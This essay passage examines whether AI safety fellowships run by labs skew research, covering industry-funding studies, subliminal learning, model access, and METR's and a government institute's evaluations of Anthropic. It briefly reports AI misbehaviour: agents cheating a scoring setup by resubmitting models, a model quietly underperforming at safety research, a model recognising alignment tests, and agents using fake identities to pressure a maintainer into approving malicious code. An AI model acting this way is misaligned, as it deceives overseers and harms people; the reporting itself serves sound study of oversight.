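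Most of this effect arose because companies' trials were more likely to be published if their own drug did well. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly before starting them. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had designed the trials to favor their own drugs, at least in the features the data covered.

This finding may not count against industrial selection, which works through methods, because Oostrom compared trials that used the same standard outcomes. The study couldn't have detected a whole field choosing the wrong outcome, as the heart specialists did.

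### What studies of technology companies measure

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They searched the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for financial ties to any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had directly received a grant or award. When they also counted past jobs and funding during graduate study, 125 of 148 (84%) had ties. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 32 of 33 did.

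The remaining professors couldn't be classified. If none of them had ties, the overall share would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) nevertheless cites the study as showing ties for "the large majority of academic CS faculty", without mentioning the missing data or that all the professors came from four elite universities. An internship many years earlier could also count as a tie. The study measures how many professors have had a reason to favour these companies but doesn't test whether they did.

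In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) studied the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying funders mainly from the acknowledgements. Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funders and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than they cited other work.

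These figures probably understate the companies' role, since company employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder. They also don't measure whether the findings are biased, because misleading and excellent papers can both attract many citations. Companies may fund people who were already doing well, or projects that need a lot of computing and have broad appeal.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue from examples, mostly about social media, and don't try to measure an overall effect. In one example, Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 US election together. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Trump by 2.6%. That result would have been statistically significant by the usual test on its own, but it wasn't after the researchers corrected for having run many tests. Meta had used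 a more lenient standard when reporting that its products improved well-being. Correcting for many tests is normal practice, so the fair complaint is that the standards differed, and even that might have an innocent explanation.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' other main example concerns the choice of research subject. Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing falsehoods, which treats users' behaviour, rather than the platform's design, as the problem. The academics in the election project also needed Meta's approval for their experiments, an arrangement the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues still don't want to separate companies and universities completely, because collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get.

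Several of the same researchers then counted industry ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) report that 49% of the papers had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% mentioned a tie anywhere in the paper. Among papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with such a tie. The definition of a tie is broad and includes writing a paper with a company's employee or receiving Microsoft money for a study of Facebook.

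Two of their results fit industrial selection. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Research on why people share misinformation had more industry ties than expected, while research on how platforms themselves work had few. But grants in most fields also go disproportionately to a few successful people, and scientists who wanted to study users may have sought out the companies. The researchers say they can't show that money redirected anyone's attention.

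O'Connor also helped write the selective-sharing model, and Bruner worked on both models, so counting the papers overstates how many independent sources this literature has.

Some evidence doesn't suggest that industry funding skews research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 papers they studied into five subject areas, and in three of them, including mental health and political behaviour, industry ties were about as common as in the whole sample. Abdalla and Abdalla criticise technology companies' funding but accept that most of the work it pays for brings real advances.

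Industrial selection can occur even when the research is good, though. Holman and Bruner assume that scientists are honest, and their methods spread through the extra research they produce. Whether that is good for the field depends on whether the methods are good.

### How well the analogy fits lab-run fellowships

The numbers from medicine are the hardest to apply to AI safety research. A drug trial compares a sponsor's product with another treatment or a placebo on a standard outcome, so a reader can tell whether the result favours the sponsor. A fellow's paper on why AI monitors fail has no favourable result in that sense, so it would be meaningless to say that lab funding makes one 1.27 times as likely. Papers that compare models from several labs are more like drug trials. With enough of them, someone could repeat Oostrom's test and see whether a lab's model looks safer when that lab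 pays for the comparison.

Industrial selection carries over best to lab-run fellowships, because Holman and Bruner's model of it already includes training. Fellowships give a company more direct influence than the model does. In the model, a company can only make newcomers more likely to copy the methods it prefers, whereas in a fellowship its own staff teach the newcomers. Suppose a lab's preferred methods account for 20% of the field's output, and 100 newcomers arrive. If they all copy at random in proportion to output, 20 will learn those methods. If 30 learn them in the lab's fellowship and the other 70 copy at random, 14 of the 70 will also learn them, for a total of 44.

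The model also requires honest researchers to disagree about methods, as they plainly do in AI safety. Few safety projects have an outcome as definite as a patient's death, so researchers rely on substitute measures, and a fellow with four months will tend to choose one that gives an answer quickly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that its measure of sparse autoencoders' accuracy was a poor guide to their practical use, just as the heart specialists' count of heartbeats was a poor guide to whether patients survived. The team corrected its own mistake, so working for a company doesn't stop people from noticing a bad measure. Industry-funded heart specialists also helped correct theirs, but only after the drugs had been in wide use for years.

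The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Lawsuits produced documents showing what the tobacco companies knew and intended, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they have no similar documents for technology companies. They also say they chose the comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which is a reason to be careful with it. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of some AI labs warn that theirs could be catastrophic. A lab can also immediately use a better monitor that a fellow invents, whereas a cigarette company had little use for research on the dangers of smoking.

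Labs can benefit from some kinds of bad news. A study showing that models blackmail people may help a lab fix the fault before customers encounter it, or give the lab a reputation for candour. Sponsorship bias in AI safety therefore has no obvious direction, and counting alarming and reassuring papers would not reveal it. Hueper's work on asbestos suggests checking instead whether a field produces true and useful research on dangers its sponsors can tolerate but little on those they can't. The first group includes faults in a model that engineers can repair, and the second includes a lab's decision to release a model too early. Only the first group appears among the fellows' projects that Anthropic highlights.

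Defenders also point out that many safety researchers feared AI long before any lab paid them. This is a good answer to the charge that the labs bought the field's beliefs, but it doesn't rule out industrial selection, since Morganroth also held his views before industry funded him. People who fear AI disagree about what to do, and a lab has more use for those who want to improve its models than for those who want it to stop. But the field also influenced the labs, so when a lab and an outside researcher agree on a method, the lab may have learned it from the field.

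Selective publication could carry over to AI research too. AI experiments are often cheap, so a lab can run many in private and publish only the ones it likes, and the field has no general equivalent of the trial registers that seem to have helped in medicine. But outsiders can repeat many of these experiments in a few days if they use external infrastructure, which nobody can do with a drug trial. The danger is greatest for results that depend on internal access, because outsiders can't check them.

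A warning for independent funders in other fields also applies to AI safety, with little change. A fellow who has had a lab's compute budget and an experienced mentor will often have a better paper than someone who worked alone. A foundation or university that simply picks the applicants with the best papers will tend to choose people the labs have already picked and pay for more of the same research. Ignoring work done at a lab, as the public funder did in the more successful simulation, would correct for this, but it would also penalise some fellows who did excellent work and would have done it anywhere.

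## Does relevant safety work need a lab's models and compute?

Defenders of lab-run fellowships start from the claim that relevant safety work needs a lab's resources. A lab can supply at least seven: money for compute, unreleased models, the weights and internal states of models, training runs, records of how people use the models, skilled mentors, and a way to get findings into products. Anyone with a large enough budget can buy compute, but nobody outside a lab can buy early access to its next model. Grouping all seven under "access" makes a fellowship sound more necessary than it is, because every fellow gets the compute but few get the unreleased model.

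### What fellows can use

Anthropic's fellows "primarily use external infrastructure", and OpenAI's fellows have no internal access, so fellows at both companies run most or all of their experiments on models that other people can also use.

At least one fellow's project depended partly on access to a lab's internal model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), whose first author was an Anthropic fellow, used small open models for most of its experiments. One experiment, which no outsider could have run, used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training.

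Anthropic's newer programmes offer more access. Anthropic says that people on its Residency will work with frontier models, preferably from its San Francisco offices. The philosophers, lawyers and economists on the Conceptual Reasoning fellowship will get "frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tooling", according to Anthropic's job posting. The tooling is internal, but "frontier" could just mean the best model already on sale. Part of these fellows' work is to make Claude more capable, so not all of the extra access will go to safety.

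Needing access is therefore a better reason to take a job at a lab than to take an ordinary fellowship there. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. But even a job may not provide enough access. Transformer also reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

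For an ordinary fellow, the benefit that is hard to find elsewhere is a mentor from the lab. A mentor can say which experiments colleagues have already tried and which problems tend to disappear in larger models, without showing the fellow any of the evidence. This advice could save a newcomer months, but it may also lead the fellow to drop an idea for reasons they can't check.

### The price of a fellow

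An Anthropic fellow costs about $127,000, before benefits, office space and the mentor's time. That covers $3,850 a week for about 17⅓ weeks, plus $15,000 a month for compute.

The mentor's time would add only about $19,000 to the lab's costs for a whole placement, assuming four hours a week with one fellow, a salary of $550,000 and a 2,000-hour working year. The salary is a commenter's figure for Anthropic's mid-level staff. A foundation could afford that too, but it can't hire a lab's researcher for those hours unless the lab agrees.

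A foundation could pay the rest. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer. Training 200 fellows on Anthropic's 2026 terms would cost about $25 million, roughly an eighth of that. The foundation would have to find new money or take it from groups it already supports, but it wouldn't have to build a new organisation. Constellation, a Berkeley non-profit, already manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship and runs the workspace there, and could presumably do the same for another funder.

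A foundation could also run a cheaper programme. The stipend and compute for a MATS fellow come to $32,500, so $127,000 would cover nearly four fellows, though their stay would be shorter and housing and meals would be extra.

For a government, $25 million is a small sum. The obstacle is more likely to be a lack of interest than the cost, since Transformer reports that US federal funding agencies have limited interest in alignment research. So newcomers who don't want a lab's money depend on a small group of donors.

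### The compute gap between labs and universities

Universities are the obvious alternative to labs, but most have much less computing power. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied how this gap opened up, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They chose 2012 as the turning point because a neural network trained on graphics processors (GPUs) won a well-known image-recognition contest that year, which suddenly gave researchers a reason to want a lot of expensive hardware. They then used conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without the change.

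Ahmed and Wahed estimate that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have. The world's top 50 universities published 40 more, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute these changes partly to compute, but companies also had private datasets and were hiring professors away from universities.

Those figures are old, and even elite universities can no longer afford to build a leading model. Transformer puts the requirement in 2025 at more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars of compute. A fellowship's compute budget is far too small for that, though it is plenty for adapting and testing a small model. If a powerful GPU rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), $15,000 a month keeps about seven of them running day and night.

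But most safety projects don't involve building a frontier model, and two of the best-known projects by Anthropic's fellows show how much people can do without one.

### Subliminal learning

The fellows who discovered subliminal learning were in the Anthropic pilot, which limited projects to public APIs and open-source models. They found that a "student" model could pick up a "teacher" model's preference for owls from lists of numbers. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the student is usually a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from, and researchers can give the teacher its trait by instructing it or training it further.

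A toy model shows why the shared starting point matters. The teacher and student both start with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, set to 0. Each model's preference for owls is *a*, and the number it outputs is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 1, so its output also rises to 1. The student is then trained only to output 1 instead of 0, without access to the teacher's *a*. Because both weights affect the output equally, ordinary training raises each to 0.5, so the student's preference for owls also rises to 0.5.

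If a student's preference for owls depends on a third weight, *c*, which has no effect on the numbers it writes, the student can copy the teacher's numbers perfectly without developing that preference.

A real model has billions of weights, but a similar argument applies. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about JΔ_T. Suppose the student starts from the same weights and learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One small training step changes its weights by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the step size, so

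Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the training material is about, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. A student that started from other weights has a different J, so the inequality needn't hold. The argument covers only one small step and concerns weights rather than preferences, so it helps explain the owl result but doesn't guarantee it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* gives a more concrete account, in which a single direction in the teacher's internal activity carries the trait. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing its data, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

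Anthropic tells applicants that subliminal learning "only occurs when teacher and student share the same base model". That claim now looks too strong, given research by people who did not work at a lab. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) came out of a summer programme run by EleutherAI, a non-profit that works on open models. Tang was an independent researcher and Anand was at the University of Cincinnati.

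They mainly used Pythia, a set of small open models. Some versions of Pythia share their starting weights but were trained on their data in a different order, and others differ in both. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the data order both differed, only 19% of students exceeded every control, and the typical rise among them was 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another family of models, OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. The effect can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is then usually very weak.

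The models' small size was an advantage here. The counts Tang and colleagues give imply roughly 70,000 training runs, far too many to do with a frontier model. A lab is also unlikely to train its flagship several times just to test the effect of different starting weights. Many versions of a small model can be more useful than one version of a large one for finding out which shared property matters.

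### Circuit tracing

Researchers can study subliminal learning largely from a model's outputs, but interpretability research needs the model's weights. Companies don't provide these through an API, though researchers can download them for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic fellows mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, worked on open-source circuit tracing, the method that produces attribution graphs.

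For example, suppose someone asks a model which language people speak in the city with the Eiffel Tower. The graph might show a feature for the tower feeding into one for France, which feeds into the answer "French". This is only a hypothesis about how the model works, but a researcher can test it by turning the France feature down and a Japan feature up. If the answer changes to "Japanese", the hypothesis is much more plausible, and if it doesn't change, the graph was probably misleading.

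According to Anthropic, anyone can now trace circuits, annotate the graphs and run such tests on the models that the tools support. The project needed a closed model far less than it needed a mentor who understood the method. But the graphs describe only the open model, so someone who wants to know how the latest Claude reached an answer still needs Claude's weights.

Lindsey's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested needed a lab's access, because his team changed the model's internal activity before its release. An outsider with only an API could have noticed that the model behaved well in tests, but would have had a much harder time finding out why.

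### What only insiders can study

Access to training runs is the hardest thing for outsiders to replace. Google reported a penalty it had applied by accident, and OpenAI reported a model that quietly did worse at safety research. Both reports relied on what the companies could see of their own systems. Outsiders can study training on models like Pythia, whose developers released saved versions from many stages of the process, but this won't show them what went wrong in a particular run at Google.

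Records of how people use AI are another case, but labs have begun to let a few outsiders study them. Anthropic (2026) ran a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and they received the resulting categories and percentages without reading any of the conversations.

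The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The contract allowed Anthropic to review the studies only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. Those are good terms, although "accuracy" is broad enough that a company could use it to dispute an unwelcome finding.

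The arrangement also has practical limits. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read the originals to check. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations. People use AI more casually in those conversations, so some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and hasn't decided how far it can expand it.

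The Oxford study, which is about how people feel while they use Claude, would be the closest match for Ilse, the physicist who wanted to know whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier. But categories from two months of conversations can't show whether a particular person became lonelier over a year. She would also be competing with established research groups for a place.

Researchers outside the labs can already study real conversations with AI through the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses them. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who helps lead it, complains in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the usage reports that AI companies publish. Researchers can use the platform to study whatever questions they like, but they don't know how typical its conversations are.

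The last thing on the list that a lab can easily supply is a route from a finding to a product. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a method for blocking new jailbreaks, which the company adopted. An outsider could have invented and published the same method, and a lab might have adopted it, but the outsider couldn't have tested it on real traffic. If people make ten million harmless requests a day and a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000, it blocks 10,000 of them. The company needs to know that number before it turns the filter on, and only the company can measure it.

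This advantage depends on the lab wanting to use a fellow's findings, so it doesn't help fellows whose work suggests that the company should sell less or wait longer.

### AI agents as research workers

Researchers now do safety work with AI models as well as on them, which could give labs a new advantage. If only a lab's staff can use the best model for assisting research, outsiders will fall behind even on questions about public models. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the most direct evidence on this.

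The researchers chose ten faults that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and set five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on it. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and carried on for up to 48 hours.

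The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and mostly preserved the models' general abilities. The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and received some for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The fair conclusion is that agents can try far more things than people can. About 2.4% of the agents' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, so someone has to watch the agents.

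The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each. Five of them working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each would take 75 GPU hours, or $225 at the price assumed earlier. The total of $1,185, which excludes the cost of scoring the models, is roughly what the team would have paid one human expert for an eight-hour day. A fellow's $60,000 compute budget would pay for about 50 projects like this.

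An outsider therefore needs a strong model to do the research, but a publicly sold model was strong enough for this. Anthropic has also released the software that organises the agents, so others can use it with their own models. Outsiders who use Claude still depend on Anthropic's prices and terms of use, as all its customers do, but Anthropic doesn't choose their research questions. Anthropic also gives free credits to outside scientists through a scheme described in *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), though the scheme isn't specifically for safety research and makes recipients somewhat more dependent on the company.

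The experiment with the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 supports the same conclusion. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable than the model it was improving. In about 60 hours, it raised that model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent was optimising for that audit, so the 65% probably overstates the improvement. The agent didn't have to be the strongest model available, but outsiders didn't have access to the unreleased model it worked on.

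Chen and colleagues also found that agents did about as well without a human expert's idea to start from as with one. This may make mentors, the main thing that fellowships offer, less valuable for faults with ready-made benchmarks, where an agent can find out within an hour whether an idea works. A mentor is most useful when there is no such score, for instance in deciding whether a question is worth four months of work. The TASTE results on judging safety proposals suggest that people still have better judgement there.

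### How well findings carry over to frontier models

Defenders of access can reply that results on small or old models may not hold for frontier models. Research on subliminal learning gives them some support. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists of numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These lists preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, but between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers found that the effect largely vanished when they made similar changes with chat models. If results differ this much between two families of small models, neither family is a safe guide to a frontier model.

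The agents' methods carried over better, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they were designed for. Other agents reduced all ten faults together in an open model with 72 billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence about faults that small models don't have. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are new at the frontier, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test. Without a test, agents have no score to improve, and an outsider can't build the test without a model that shows the fault.

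The labs also have models that outsiders can't use at all. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 refers to two internal ones. A researcher who wants to understand deception loses little by waiting two months for a model's release, but one who wants to know whether the lab should release it needs access beforehand. Outside evaluators sometimes get early access for this reason, but a newcomer on a first research project seldom has to judge whether a model should be released.

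The best reply to the defenders is that much important work needs no special access. University researchers wrote about two-thirds of the safety papers that Strauss and colleagues counted, most of them presumably without access to a lab's unreleased models. Millions of people use the public versions, so those are the right models for studying how people are misled or manipulated. The toy argument about owls can be worked out on paper. Someone drafting a law on when a lab must delay a release doesn't need a model, although talking at length with people who have trained one would help a good deal.

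## Can newcomers get training and access without depending on a lab?

Newcomers can already train at programmes not run by labs, and they can do most experiments on publicly available models. It is much harder to learn what happens inside a lab without taking its money. The table compares a lab-run fellowship with six other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the question | Who controls access | Who clears publication | Who offers the next job |
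|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-run fellowship | The lab | The fellow, from the lab's list | The lab, for anything internal | Terms not public | Often the same lab |
| Lab-run fellowship with a non-profit host | The lab | The fellow, from the lab's list | The lab, for anything internal | Depends on the contract | Often the same lab |
| Non-profit programme with mixed mentors | Donors | The fellow, from several employers' lists | Nobody, for public models | The fellow, unless a mentor's employer reviews joint papers | Mostly non-profits |
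| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | The lab, by agreement | The institute, within confidentiality terms | The institute, or a lab |
| Outside evaluator with internal data | Donors | The evaluator, within limits the lab sets | The lab | The evaluator, after the lab's redactions | The evaluator, or a lab |
| Research credits and public datasets | Someone else pays the salary | The researcher | The lab, for credits | The researcher | No effect |
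| University post | The university and its funders | The researcher or supervisor | Nobody, for public models | The researcher | A university, or a lab |

None of these arrangements removes every kind of dependence, and those that offer the most internal access tend to give researchers the least freedom to publish.

### Non-profit programmes and hosts

A fellow at a lab may depend on one employer for a stipend, a reference, permission to publish and a job. A programme such as MATS splits these up. Donors pay the stipend, the mentor may work at a lab or somewhere else, and most alumni of such programmes go to non-profits. A fellow who falls out with a mentor still has an income and can ask the organisers for help. This protection is worth having even if the mentor proposes the same projects a lab would have.

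Constellation, which hosts fellows for both Anthropic and OpenAI, does less to reduce newcomers' dependence on a lab. It takes part in Anthropic's applications and interviews, which makes the lab somewhat less directly involved in choosing fellows. But the published criteria are Anthropic's, and Anthropic provides the funding and its staff propose most of the projects.

A host could do more if a lab gave it the whole budget for 60 fellows in advance, about $7.6 million at Anthropic's rates. The host could then sign the fellows' contracts, keep paying someone whose results annoyed the lab, and rule on disputes about publication. It would still want the lab to send another cohort, which would limit how firmly it took a fellow's side. A host that worked for two labs would have a little more freedom to side with fellows, since it could probably survive losing one.

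Fellows also share a building, Constellation, with METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models. A fellow there can have lunch with someone whose job is to scrutinise the fellow's sponsor. But the evaluators spend their days among people they may have to criticise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". A newcomer could easily come to think of such closeness as normal.

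### University posts, credits and public data

A permanent university post gives a researcher the most freedom to choose questions and publish, but newcomers seldom have one. A doctoral student depends on a supervisor for years, compared with months for a fellow, and the supervisor may well have received money from a technology company. But a company that gave the supervisor a grant can't normally stop the student's thesis, so the student is better protected than a fellow in that respect.

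Free credits from a lab don't affect a researcher's salary or choice of question, but they create more dependence the more they would cost to replace. A small grant could replace $5,000 of credits, but a researcher who has built a project around $500,000 of them will worry about renewal. Public datasets and open-weight models create even less dependence, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. However, they go out of date and don't come with a mentor.

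### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR is the best-documented example of outsiders getting access to a lab without being employed there. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use.

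*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access included scores for models that Anthropic had not released and forecasts for a future one. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

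METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

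METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that Anthropic would be working at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same compute), key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

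Anthropic would probably have made most of these redactions even if the result had been more flattering, because a rival could use a list of its bottlenecks whether or not Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusion, which is uncomfortable for a company whose chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

It is more worrying that a lab that controls access can prevent an unwelcome finding without redacting anything, by stopping a check before it is finished. METR had planned to look at how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached any conclusion. The figures might have helped competitors, but they would also have shown how much of its compute the company devotes to safety. That subject is sensitive because OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly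 got only a small fraction of the computing power it had been promised.

### How much METR's independence is worth

Formal rights are a poor guide to how much a lab removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a shorter review of another part of the August report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But the acceleration study had much more to redact because it drew on raw data about how Anthropic builds its models, while the shorter review relied on a single internal report.

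Private access can still improve what the public learns. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

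Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its access lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and its people are too close to the people they assess. Gyges compares them with accountants, who would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their best internal models and a good deal of private information, and had no right to approve the public report. But any company could have left the pilot without outsiders knowing, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement about which redactions to resist. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly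 defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR has criticized Anthropic without losing its access. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for the acceleration study. One case proves little, and Anthropic might have reacted worse to harsher criticism, but the case suggests that Anthropic doesn't punish every critic.

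Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team will publish its results, though Anthropic can require some redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Under Anthropic's standard of independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic's own fellows would not meet that standard because they live on its stipend, but they aren't asked to audit the company.

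Six places can help few newcomers, whereas Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows. The work also requires secrecy. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about work on a non-public model, which they discuss using codenames (METR, 2026). A junior evaluator could therefore have less to tell a future employer about their work than a lab fellow who had used public models.

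Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for people to rely on opaque judgements. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, she says. Opacity also limits training. A newcomer can learn from METR's report that Anthropic is probably moving twice as fast, but can't study most of the evidence that persuaded METR or learn to weigh it.

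### Government testing

A government institute can use public money to test a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute did this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in such tests much less reassuring, which is useful to know before a lab decides on a release.

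The institute has also published an account of tests that went wrong. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, quotes its incident report on a security evaluation in which AI agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. The episode embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, so its publication is good evidence that government testers can release bad news.

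But the institute has mostly relied on labs agreeing to provide models, so a lab could refuse it, as it could refuse METR. A government that hopes to attract AI companies also has reasons not to offend them, and its priorities can change with its ministers. Newcomers usually need a job at the institute to get this kind of access, and such a job may be harder to get than a fellowship.

Legal powers would make access less dependent on labs' goodwill. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, including METR's full report. A subpoena might get the redacted evidence to legislators, but it would not train anybody, and a lab that expected one might keep fewer written records.

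### Is money from outside the labs independent?

Programmes that take no money from labs depend heavily on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, whose main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A newcomer could take a course, a fellowship and a first job at three different non-profits, and the same funder could pay for all three. If that funder's staff thought a research agenda was hopeless, the newcomer might find it almost as hard to pursue as if a lab had refused to support it.

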